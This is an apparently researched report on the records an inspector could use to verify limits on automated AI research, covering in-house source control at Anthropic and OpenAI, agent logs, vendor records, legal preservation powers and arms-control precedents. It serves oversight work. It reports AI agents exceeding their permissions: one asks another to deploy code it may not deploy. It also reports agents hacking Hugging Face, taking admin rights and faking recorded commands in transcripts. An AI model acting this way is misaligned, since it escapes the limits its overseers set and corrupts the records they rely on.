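During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each moved their main code to an in-house source control system. If agent-7 pushes commit B at a lab that uses GitHub's cloud service, GitHub, an outside company, writes the push record. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the lab now writes and stores that record, and can delete it. An inspector therefore needs to know which system a lab runs and which other companies may have kept traces of the same work.

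### Anthropic's Scion and Antique

Anthropic keeps its main code in a monorepo, one large repository that many teams share. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that merges into it had risen from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September, and that source control had become its biggest development bottleneck. Within five months it moved the monorepo from Git to Scion, an in-house version control system. It also built its own code access controls and Antique, a code review tool that replaced pull requests.

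The monorepo probably includes research code, because Anthropic lists research jobs among the programs that download from it. An inspector would still have to ask whether any team runs experiments from other repositories.

A Git server never receives a commit that an agent discards before pushing. With Scion, the server creates the commits and does the merging and rebasing, according to Park's *Anthropic Scion* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's account. If an agent commits a forbidden training method and discards it ten minutes later, the server has already created the commit. This could close one of the largest gaps in a Git server's records, provided Anthropic keeps the discarded commits.

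Scion's design makes this easy. Its equivalent of a commit is a changeset, which Anthropic describes as an entry in a write-ahead log (quoted in Paharia, 2026, *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke*). A write-ahead log is a list to which a database adds each change before applying it. A changeset lists the files that changed and points to their contents in blob storage, a service that stores large numbers of separate files. Editing B should therefore add new entries and leave the old ones unchanged. Scion also doesn't need the regular repacking during which Git normally deletes unreachable data.

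Databases often trim old log entries, and a company can delete files from blob storage at any time. An inspector should ask for the deletion rules that cover each.

Paharia led the design of a very similar data model for Mononoke, Meta's source control server, and argues that Anthropic copied it. Anthropic has since added a footnote naming Mononoke. Mononoke is open source, so an inspector can study how such a server works before visiting the lab. A Mononoke changeset contains its parents' hashes, as a Git commit does. If Scion works the same way, an old changeset ID would prove as much as an old commit ID. The two kinds of ID wouldn't match, though, so an inspector with Git IDs from before the move would need a table linking them to changesets.

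Scion also makes missing branches less informative. Anthropic discourages developers from using branches other than the main branch and release branches, so most drafts probably have no branch leading to them. A commit like this in a Git repository is a reason to ask the lab about it, but in Scion it may be normal for unfinished work.

Stray copies are also rarer with Scion. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) describes the design as trading offline independence for less local data. A Scion user's machine keeps a limited cache and, by default, only some of the files. A Git user's clone, by contrast, might preserve B for a month after Dana's force-push. No Scion server holds the whole repository, so copying one server's disk wouldn't give an inspector all the code.

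Copies from before the move may survive. At the peak, Anthropic ran hundreds of internal Git mirrors and also kept snapshots of the repository in blob storage. The inspector should ask what happened to these mirrors and snapshots.

### OpenAI's Pando

OpenAI still uses Git but has replaced the server with Pando, which it describes as a Git-compatible backend (OpenAI, 2026). Pando has handled live traffic since April 2026, and all work on OpenAI's monorepo now runs on it, according to Park's *OpenAI Pando* (2026). It sends out about a petabyte of data a day, some of it to research jobs, so the monorepo probably contains research code too.

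Because developers and agents still use ordinary Git, they still have clones and reflogs.

| | GitHub's cloud service | Pando | Scion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the server | GitHub | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Where an agent makes a commit | In its own copy | In its own copy | On the server |
| Does the server receive a commit that the agent soon discards? | Only if the agent pushed it | Only if the agent pushed it | Yes |
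| What the agent's machine keeps | A Git clone | A Git clone | A limited cache and some files |

The clones may be incomplete. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, an engineer on the source control team at the data company Databricks, reports knowing of no huge monorepo in which users' machines and servers play equal roles, even with Git. Git lets users download just recent history or certain folders, which saves time when a repository is very large. A clone of recent history from Monday evening would still include B, but might lack some files.

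Pando, OpenAI's Git backend, may preserve overwritten commits. According to OpenNET's *Компания OpenAI представила Pando, высокопроизводительный бэкенд для Git* (2026), Pando keeps packfiles, the compressed bundles in which Git sends and stores data, as unchangeable objects in shared storage, and branch pointers in a separate database. Dana's force-push would change a pointer in the database but not the packfile that contains B. Pando also reuses the packfiles it receives instead of making a new one for each download. The original packfile might therefore show exactly what agent-7 pushed on Monday, and the storage service might have its own record of when it arrived.

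An unchangeable packfile can still be deleted. OpenAI's account has a section on compaction, which normally means combining many small files into fewer large ones. Compaction could keep B or drop it, depending on how OpenAI does it. Even a surviving packfile might not be enough to reconstruct B, because a push leaves out data the server already has.

The inspector should also ask whether OpenAI logs every change to a branch pointer. A pointer database needs only each branch's current tip, but the tests for forced pushes and missing entries also need the earlier tips. Pando updates each branch independently and doesn't guarantee a consistent snapshot of the whole repository. The inspector could order the pushes to one branch by their tips, but would have to rely on the server's clocks to order pushes across branches.

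### Google, Meta and other labs

Google and Meta built their own source control systems long before coding agents became common. Google's is called Piper. Meta's engineering teams work in one large monorepo, according to Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025). Meta's *Sapling* (2022) says the company's source control stores developers' in-progress code as well as the history of all code. Meta's servers may therefore hold drafts that nobody ever merged.

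An inspector has no outside host to ask about code in these repositories. But some AI researchers at Google DeepMind or Meta may keep their experiments in separate repositories, outside the company-wide monorepo.

Labs choose whether to publish such details. An inspector can't assume that DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI or Mistral uses any of these arrangements, and should first ask for a list of the lab's repositories and the servers that host them. A smaller lab may find GitHub or a self-hosted GitLab server good enough.

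That could change quickly, because building a replacement takes much less work with AI agents. Seven people built Scion. One engineer designed Pando, a team of agents wrote the code, and the system went from design to live use in ten weeks. Other labs could leave their outside hosts just as fast, for ordinary engineering reasons.

### Records left with a former host

The Information's *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft's GitHub* suggests that GitHub hosted at least some of OpenAI's code before Pando. The blogger stephenvantran (2026) dates the report to March 4 and lists several long GitHub outages in the months before it. OpenAI's own explanation is that from late 2025 the system serving its monorepo couldn't handle the load and at one point fell below 90 percent reliability.

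Any push records that GitHub has for the monorepo stop at OpenAI's move to Pando. If the code was on GitHub's cloud service and the move was complete by the end of April, then under GitHub's standard retention periods the audit log's push entries would have expired in early May and most other entries by late October. An inspector who arrived in December would find nothing about the monorepo in that log, but could still find entries in a copy if OpenAI had streamed the log elsewhere.

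Pull requests last longer, since GitHub keeps them for as long as the repository exists. But the lab can delete the old repository after moving its code elsewhere, and it has a good security reason not to leave code on a server it no longer uses. An agreement that limits AI research could require labs to keep the old repository for a set time.

Anthropic changed its review system gradually. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart of the company's daily merges in which Antique's change requests first appear in late May, begin to outnumber pull requests in mid-June and almost fully replace them by mid-July. An inspector looking into a June change would have to search both systems.

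The older pull requests may be on an outside host or on a server that Anthropic ran itself. Either way, they probably cover only a small part of the year's work, since merges rose from around 3,000 per weekday in late May to 30,401 on September 9, the highest day on the chart. Most changes from 2026 probably have review records only in Antique.

### Agent session logs

A lab that runs agents on its own models also holds the records of what people asked those agents to do. Each prompt and response passes through the lab's servers, so no outside model provider has a copy.

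Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company logs every tool call, message between agents and automated approval in its SIEM, a system that gathers security logs in one place and raises alerts. Clinton reports that Claude writes about 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic. The company treats agents as a new type of insider threat and wants to be able to trace any decision afterwards.

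Such a log could show an inspector why agent-7 wrote B and who or what told it to. A tool call that writes a file may also contain the code, although Clinton doesn't say how much of each call Anthropic keeps, or for how long. Anthropic logs each approval with the reasoning behind it, and people review a sample. These approval records should therefore be more informative than those at Manji's company, where nobody had noted which approvals were an agent's own decision.

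Clinton describes an incident that shows why messages between agents matter. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigated software failures asked another Claude instance over Slack, a workplace chat service, to push a fix. The first agent had no permission to deploy code, but the second could write it. A human review step caught the request, as Anthropic had intended. Agents at Anthropic now routinely talk to each other on Slack.

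If one agent asked another over Slack to implement a forbidden training method, the commit would probably name only the agent that wrote the code. The inspector would need the messages to identify the agent that made the request. Slack would normally have a copy, although a customer's administrators can usually delete messages or set how long Slack keeps them.

Some session logs are on the machine where the agent works. Danjou explains in *how entire works under the hood* that Claude Code writes each session to a file there. He also describes Entire, a third-party tool that reads this file and saves a snapshot of the code to a hidden "shadow branch" each time the agent finishes a turn. These snapshots could contain a training method that the agent never committed. Each shadow branch's name includes the first seven characters of the ID of the commit the agent started from, which would help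 an inspector match the branch to the repository.

These local records are easy to lose, so an inspector would have to ask for them early. Claude Code keeps them for only about 30 days, and Anthropic has moved its coding from laptops to remote virtual machines, which a company can wipe centrally.

### Records at outside companies

Labs rent many of their machines from cloud companies, which need to know how much each customer uses. In the earlier example, agent-7's overnight job used 256 GPUs for 14 hours, or 3,584 GPU-hours. If the lab paid by the hour, the bill should include those hours even if an administrator had deleted the job from the lab's own scheduler. If the lab had reserved the GPUs for a year, the bill would be the same whether the GPUs ran the job or sat idle.

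A cloud company may also store the code itself, if the lab keeps its blob storage there. The lab can normally delete its files and may hold the only encryption keys. The company's storage records could still show that the lab deleted 40 terabytes the day before an inspection, but not what the files contained.

An outside vendor may run the lab's experiment tracker, build system or security log. The lab's settings determine which records the vendor holds, and the lab's administrators can often delete them. If the lab runs the same software on its own machines, the vendor may have no records.

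Published software is much harder to take back. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code. The leak exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the code had dozens of switches for unreleased features that seemed finished. Anthropic said human error in packaging caused the leak. This was product code rather than research code, but anyone who downloaded the release could keep a copy, whatever Anthropic later did to its own repository.

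Open-source projects can hold a lab's code too. OpenAI publishes its improvements to Git's client software and sends them to the Git project, whose contributors keep their own copies. A lab is unlikely to send forbidden research to such a project, so these copies would mostly cover the tools used to support it.

Security auditors may hold a small sample of a lab's internal records. To check that a lab reviews its code, an auditor can pick some changes and record who approved each one. A lab that merged 30,000 changes a day would merge about 11 million a year, so a sample of 60 would have about a 1 in 180,000 chance of including any particular change.

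The sample is much better at revealing large deletions. If the lab later deleted 5 percent of its review records at random, the chance that all 60 sampled records would survive is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 percent. An inspector who looked them up would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the lab doesn't know which changes the auditor picked, or can't avoid deleting their records.

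The table lists the main holders. "Neither" means that the record doesn't identify a commit or contain its code.

| Record | Holder | Who can delete it | Usual retention | ID-only or content copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and review records on an in-house system | The lab | The lab | The lab decides | ID-only, with some code in reviews |
| Overwritten code on an in-house system | The lab | The lab | The lab decides | Content copy |
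| Agent session logs | The lab | The lab | About 30 days for Claude Code's local files; otherwise the lab decides | Often a partial content copy |
| Audit log on GitHub's cloud service | GitHub | GitHub | 7 days for pushes, 180 days for most other events | Neither, for pushes |
| Old repository and pull requests | The former host | The lab, by deleting the repository | Until the lab deletes it | Content copy |
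| Build records | A build vendor such as CircleCI | Often the lab | 90 days to 2 years at CircleCI, depending on the plan | ID-only, with some code in logs |
| Experiment records | A tracker vendor such as W&B | Usually the lab | Depends on the contract | ID-only, or more if the lab saves code |
| Security logs | The lab or a log vendor | Often the lab, through its settings | Depends on the contract | Varies |
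| Job and storage records | The cloud company | The cloud company, and the lab for some logs | Varies | Neither |
| Bills | The cloud company | The cloud company | Usually years | Neither |
| Published packages | The registry and everyone who downloaded them | Each holder, for its own copy | Often indefinite | Content copy |
| Contributions to open-source projects | The project and its contributors | Each holder, for its own copy | Often indefinite | Content copy |
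| Sample of reviewed changes | The auditor | The auditor | Usually years | Usually ID-only |

### Holders with a stake in the lab

Many of these outside companies have a financial interest in the labs whose records they hold. Microsoft owns GitHub and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Google also competes with it. Salesforce, which owns Slack, has also invested in Anthropic.

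Suppliers can depend on a lab without owning any of it. W&B was bought in 2025 by CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs and has OpenAI as a major customer. CircleCI built its coding agent on Claude, according to Clinton, so it relies on Anthropic for part of its product.

A lab can also gain control of records held by an outsider if it buys the vendor that tracks its experiments. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was acquiring Neptune, an experiment tracker. Such a purchase may also give the lab control of other labs' records, unless those labs delete them first or the vendor closes its service and deletes everything.

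A large company probably wouldn't forge a log to protect an investment, because several employees would have to cooperate and the company would risk its reputation with every other customer. The company could more easily delay its answer until the retention period ran out, or search only the account the inspector had named. An inspector should therefore give little weight to an investor's statement that it found nothing, unless the investor also explains where it looked and when it normally deletes such records.

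A record holder's stake matters least when the holder supplies a copy of the content, because the inspector can check that copy, such as Microsoft's copy of B, against an ID that an unrelated company logged. If the only evidence is an entry in GitHub's records that agent-7 pushed B on Monday, the inspector has to trust GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, about the account and the time.

Common ownership can also make the evidence look more varied than it is. A lab might use GitHub for its code, publish packages on npm and rent machines from Azure. The inspector would then have push, package and job records under three brand names, but GitHub owns npm, and Microsoft owns GitHub and Azure.

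## Legal powers to preserve and obtain the records

Suppose that on Thursday an employee tells investigators that Dana overwrote commit B two days earlier. If the lab uses GitHub's cloud service, the audit log's entry for agent-7's Monday push will expire the following Monday, before investigators could obtain a search warrant that takes ten days to prepare. They therefore first need a preservation order, which makes the holder keep the record and has to take effect within hours. The production order, which makes the holder hand the record over, can wait for a judge.

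In late 2026, criminal investigators, civil litigants and some regulators have powers like these, but an international inspector does not, because no international agreement restricts automated AI research.

### Preservation requests and warrants in the United States

Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code, a US government body can require a company that stores data or carries messages for customers to preserve the records it already has. The text published by GovInfo requires the provider to keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews its request. Investigators don't need a court order, according to *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, a 2001 USENIX slide, but the request doesn't cover future records. If investigators write to GitHub on Thursday, GitHub has to save the entry for Monday's push, but not the entry for a push that agent-7 makes on Friday.

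Under the current statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators need a warrant for the contents of messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. The statute has looser rules for older contents, but since a 2010 appeals court ruling, investigators have generally obtained a warrant for those too. For other records, such as account names and times, they can use a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A court order would probably be enough for a push record, but a copy of B would probably require a warrant.

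The government can also require a provider to copy a customer's stored communications before the customer learns of the demand. Section 2704, reproduced in Justia's *Backup preservation*, gives the provider two business days to make the copy. If the section covers repositories, the copy could preserve B even if the lab then deleted the repository.

These powers have two large gaps for AI research. Breaking a voluntary research limit isn't a crime in itself, so investigators would have to suspect something else, such as fraud or lying to a federal agency. The preservation rule covers companies that serve customers, and probably doesn't reach a server that a lab runs only for its own staff, such as Anthropic's Scion or OpenAI's Pando. To get records from such a server, investigators would have to subpoena the lab or search its premises with a warrant.

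Still, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. If Dana purges B after hearing of such an investigation, the purge could be a more serious offense than anything B contained.

### Civil discovery

The parties to a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other before trial, a process called discovery. A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. At that point, a lab should suspend its automatic clean-up and tell staff not to rewrite the relevant branches.

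Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party loses because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them. The court can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. It can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The rule doesn't apply if the other side can get the same information elsewhere. If a colleague's clone still contains B, the court couldn't sanction the lab under this rule for deleting its own copy.

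Courts can also order a company to keep future records. In May 2025, the judge handling discovery in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September. A similar order could stop a lab from deleting agent session logs, but only if somebody had brought a case against the lab.

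A litigant usually can't get B from GitHub directly, because federal law bars providers from giving the contents of customers' stored communications to private litigants without consent. Instead, the court would order the lab to retrieve its own files. This approach works if the lab is honest, or if the litigant already has B's ID and can check what the lab produces.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation and AI Act

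Since August 18, 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let criminal investigators in every EU country except Denmark send orders directly to an online service provider in another EU country, without going through that country's government. A provider has 10 days to produce data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to *E-Evidence Regulation*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A preservation order lasts up to 60 days and can be extended by 30. The duty to preserve begins immediately, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm.

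The rules also reach American companies. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that providers offering services in the EU must name an establishment or representative there to receive orders. A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today*.

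According to the law firm Bird & Bird, an EU order, like the American preservation request, covers only data the provider has already stored when the order arrives. Orders for content generally require an offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years, so a country that wanted to use them to enforce a research limit would first have to make breaking the limit a crime that serious. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and many other countries hadn't finished the national arrangements by the start date, so an order may be hard to issue or enforce in some places.

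The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that don't depend on a crime. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began to apply on August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses access or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

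These existing powers come closest to what an inspector would need, but the Commission can use them only to check compliance with the Act or investigate certain serious risks. The Act doesn't limit automated AI research, exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and generally doesn't apply to research on a model before its release. The Commission could probably ask for the training code of a model on sale in Europe, but it would have a weaker case for demanding B if B belonged to an experiment that never contributed to a product. Neither article includes a separate power to order preservation, so a commit could disappear before the Commission knew to ask for it.

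State AI laws in the US don't fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require developers to keep code history, push records or build logs. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is also mainly about safety frameworks and incident reports.

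### Records rights in nuclear and chemical inspections

Arms control offers two well-developed models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons on a 1972 document, INFCIRC/153. These agreements require a country to keep accounting records of all changes in its nuclear material and operating records of how each facility ran. The country must keep both for at least five years and make them available to inspectors. The accounts must also show every correction. A similar rule for code would let developers replace B with C but require them to keep B and a note of the replacement.

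*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares a country's reports with the agency's own inspections and with other information, such as news articles and scientific papers. The country also lists all the nuclear material at a facility by type, quantity and location, and inspectors can count and measure that material. If a lab leaves a commit off its list, however, inspectors may have nothing left to check the list against.

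The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to examine any documents and records they consider relevant to their mission. It also allows short-notice "challenge" inspections at any facility in a member country, which the country can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has yet requested one.

During a challenge inspection, the inspected country can protect its secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. Chemical weapons inspectors can still look at the pipes and take samples, but at an AI lab most of the evidence is on the computers. An AI agreement that copied these protections unchanged would let the lab log off the server that holds B.

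### Proposals for AI agreements

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban the largest training runs and require approval for medium-sized ones. Before any run of more than 10²² arithmetic operations, the developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. Inspectors could read these on-site under supervision but couldn't take data away. They would also check that the code used only approved techniques.

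The draft estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week, or roughly 2,700 chip-hours, to perform 10²² operations. Agent-7's overnight job used 3,584 chip-hours. If it was a training run on H100s at the same efficiency, it would have exceeded the threshold by about a third and the lab would have had to submit the code in advance, though a run half that size would have needed no approval.

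Many useful experiments are smaller still. Scher cites an estimate that around half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each took less than about 10²¹ operations to develop, a tenth of the threshold. Scher and colleagues would ban certain research regardless of its size, but inspectors couldn't rely on the training reports to find it, so the draft suggests interviews, whistleblower protections and auditors stationed inside high-risk organizations.

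It also includes challenge inspections, which would require a country to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. That might stop someone from driving away with a rack of chips, but an administrator can delete B from their desk in minutes. For code, a duty to preserve records would have to begin when an inspection is requested and also cover the lab's vendors.

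In the 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check research restrictions, one of them close to a general right to records. High-risk organizations would keep an auditable record of their code changes, computing jobs and meeting notes, and give inspectors selected parts on request. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than resident auditors, but considers it weaker evidence. Under another proposal, an AI system would review all of a lab's code and report only possible violations. Scher notes that outsiders would struggle to confirm that the right code is reviewed every time. If the lab gave the AI system C instead of B, the review would find nothing wrong.

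Other proposals concentrate on chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss rules about models, data and code, but only for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They treat financial audits and suppliers' documents as supplements, partly because people can forge them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that inspectors couldn't yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious work. They favor checks on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms.

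That reasoning makes sense for a limit on large training runs. But agents can do much of their research in small experiments, and an inspector who wants to know what the agents changed still has to look at the code.

### Reaching vendors through national law

A treaty binds countries, not the companies that hold most of these records. If an inspector asked CircleCI for a lab's build logs, the company could refuse, and its contract with the lab might require it to. A national law would have to require vendors to preserve and hand over the records, set a penalty for refusing, and protect vendors from customer lawsuits for complying. In the US, the law would also need an exception to the rules on stored communications.

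The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is a precedent for giving treaty inspectors access through American officials, so that the inspectors don't need police powers of their own. If a company refuses an inspection, the US government can ask a judge for a warrant.

If the vendor is in another country that has joined the agreement, that country's government can use its own law to compel the vendor. If the country hasn't joined, the inspector's side may have to ask for legal assistance between governments, which often takes months and usually requires a criminal case. Members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, can ask each other to preserve data quickly, for at least 60 days, while they prepare the full request. This would save a CircleCI log that was about to expire, but only for a criminal investigation.

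The country where a vendor does business often matters more than where it stores data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must produce data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. The EU's new orders likewise apply to a provider's representative in Europe wherever the data is. A provider can then face conflicting duties, because US law generally bars it from giving customers' content directly to a foreign government without a special agreement. The EU rules let a court review such conflicts, but that takes time.

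The simplest solution may be for a national authority to order the lab to request its own records, which it can do from a vendor anywhere in the world, since customers normally have a right to their own data. But the lab, which is the party under inspection, would then handle the records before the authority received them.

### Getting the records directly from the holder

Financial auditors face the same difficulty when they check how much money a company says it has in the bank. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US, updated its standard on this for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The auditor has to choose what to confirm, send the request to the bank and receive the answer directly, not through the company. The auditor can also look at the bank's own records, for example through a secure website.

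Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported in two Philippine banks probably didn't exist. Both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the documents showing the accounts were fake. The Financial Times reported that for three years the auditor, EY, hadn't asked a bank in Singapore directly about other large sums Wirecard claimed to have there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

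An inspector should get GitHub's push records from its legal department rather than accept a spreadsheet of them from the lab, and should use a contact address that the lab didn't supply. The inspector should also request every push to the repository during the week in question rather than ask GitHub to confirm the lab's list, because someone who checks only the listed pushes may not notice that one is missing.

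Direct contact isn't foolproof. The Philippine banks suspected that some of their own junior employees had helped with the forgeries. For an important record, the inspector might therefore ask two people at the vendor, or ask to see the system itself.

If the lab runs its own server, there is no outside holder to ask for the records. The next best option is for the inspector to run the search on the server or watch an administrator run it. This prevents the lab from handing over an altered spreadsheet, but the lab could still have altered the database itself.

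### Consent before a dispute

A vendor can answer much faster if the lab has already given permission. US securities brokers must arrange something similar under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which sets out which records they must keep and for how long. If another company stores a broker's records, that company must file a written promise with the Commission. In the traditional version, the company agrees to let officials examine the records and to provide copies promptly.

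That promise is poorly suited to cloud storage, because the customer controls the files and may hold the only encryption keys. In 2022, the Commission added an alternative for such cases, in which the storage company promises to help officials get access as far as it can and not to obstruct them.

The same amendments let brokers keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that officials can recreate the original. An ordinary Git server would meet neither requirement if it let Dana force-push over B and later deleted B.

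An AI agreement could require labs to get similar promises from their code host, build service, experiment tracker and cloud company. The lab would name the records, consent to their release and instruct the vendor to preserve them if the inspector asks. In the US, the lab's consent would also remove a legal obstacle, since a provider can disclose stored content if the customer consents. Because the lab could still switch vendors or withdraw its consent, the agreement should require notice before either and treat withdrawal during an inspection as a violation.

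### Full revision histories in SCO v. IBM

An inspector might want to ask for everything. In 2003, the software company SCO sued IBM, claiming among other things that IBM had put protected code from the Unix operating system into Linux, a free competitor to Unix. SCO wanted to trace how the code had developed, so it asked for the complete history of AIX and Dynix, two versions of Unix that IBM owned.

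IBM had already handed over many released versions and objected that producing the rest would be a huge burden. In January 2005, Magistrate Judge Brooke Wells nevertheless ordered it to produce all versions and changes, including those in its internal version control system. IBM estimated that this could mean about two billion lines of code. She also ordered IBM to identify the 3,000 people who had contributed most to the two systems and say what each had changed.

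The history didn't make SCO's accusations much clearer. SCO eventually listed 294 items that it said IBM had misused, and in 2006 Wells threw out nearly two-thirds of them because SCO hadn't identified the versions, files and lines involved. She compared this to accusing someone of shoplifting and then handing them the store's entire catalog to find what they had stolen. The rest of the case continued until 2021, when IBM settled for $14.25 million.

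The case suggests that a court will order a company to produce a full revision history if it is relevant enough, but that a history of that size is of little use without a specific question. An inspector who already has commit B's ID from the push records can request only B and its parent.

### Objections to disclosure

Labs have good reasons to resist even a narrow request. A commit may contain a training technique that is very valuable to a competitor, and the inspectors may come from a rival country. A central archive of several labs' code would also attract spies. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that lets a country show it is complying may also make it less secure.

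Inspectors could be allowed to read the code without taking it away. INFCIRC/153 already lets a country keep its most sensitive facility designs on its own premises, provided the IAEA can return to examine them. American courts often protect source code similarly, by having the other side's experts read it on a computer with no internet connection and limiting how many pages they can print. For an inspection, the computer should also have a hashing program that both sides have checked, so that the inspector can confirm that the commit on the screen is B.

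For much of the work, inspectors don't need the code at all. The lab could give them an ID-only version of its push records, with labels in place of branch and account names:

| Field | Lab's record | Inspector's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | new-optimizer-test | Branch 17 |
| Account | dana | Account 4 |
| Old tip | B's full ID | B's full ID |
| New tip | C's full ID | C's full ID |
| Time | Tuesday 08:05 | Tuesday 08:05 |

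Labels replace the real names because a branch name can reveal an idea. The inspector can still see that Account 4 moved Branch 17 from commit B to commit C, but needs the parent IDs or the server's forced-push mark to tell whether this overwrote B. The lab would keep the list of real names in a sealed file, in case the inspector later had reason to ask who Account 4 was.

This also helps protect personal data. Push records show when people work, and review comments and agent sessions can contain private remarks. In the New York Times case, OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to handing over ChatGPT conversations, and the court settled on a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. A sample is less useful for finding one hidden commit, so an inspector would probably need all the IDs but only a few conversations.

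When someone has to read the code, the lab and the inspector could choose a neutral expert. The expert would read B and answer an agreed question, such as whether it adds a new training method, without describing the method to the inspector. Baker and colleagues also suggest AI auditors, whose memory the lab could wipe afterwards, though they doubt that such systems are reliable enough yet. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind could make verification credible without exposing secrets. A trusted human expert could read a single commit now, but for thousands of commits the lab and the inspector would have to trust software.

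The remaining objection is that inspectors will demand records just in the hope that something turns up. Preservation powers are especially open to this because they are easy to use. In *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account*, the American Civil Liberties Union complains that US investigators regularly have providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts just in case. It argues that before copying an account without a warrant, the government should have probable cause and reason to think that someone will destroy the evidence.

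That standard would be hard to meet here, because a lab's ordinary clean-up can delete B before anyone has grounds for suspicion. A fairer compromise might be to let inspectors preserve a wide range of records but limit which ones they can read. The lab or its vendor would keep the preserved copy, and the inspector would have to give a specific reason, such as a named missing commit, before opening any of it.

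### Voluntary access at OpenAI

A lab can also let outsiders in without a legal order. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, concerns an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate.

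OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from a package store that the agents had used as a message board, and around 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for what they wanted. At first they had only about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set.

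To find out how much was still missing, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

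Agents had faked some of their recorded commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it might have missed more skillful ones. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to its conclusions. The investigation stopped at July 13, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents compromised more of its systems after that date.

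OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, agents had obtained administrator rights on a cluster that ran the package store, so METR couldn't rule out that they had already changed or deleted messages. A preservation order on July 13, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, would have given them a week less to do so.

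## Depositing hashes outside the lab in advance

If OpenAI had sent an outside party a hash of its agents' message board every hour, METR could have checked OpenAI's copy of the board against those hashes. A lab can create an anchored log of its push records in the same way, by keeping the log itself and sending an outsider a short hash of it at regular intervals. The lab has to start before any dispute, because a hash can't reveal changes made before it was deposited.

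### A hash chain over push records

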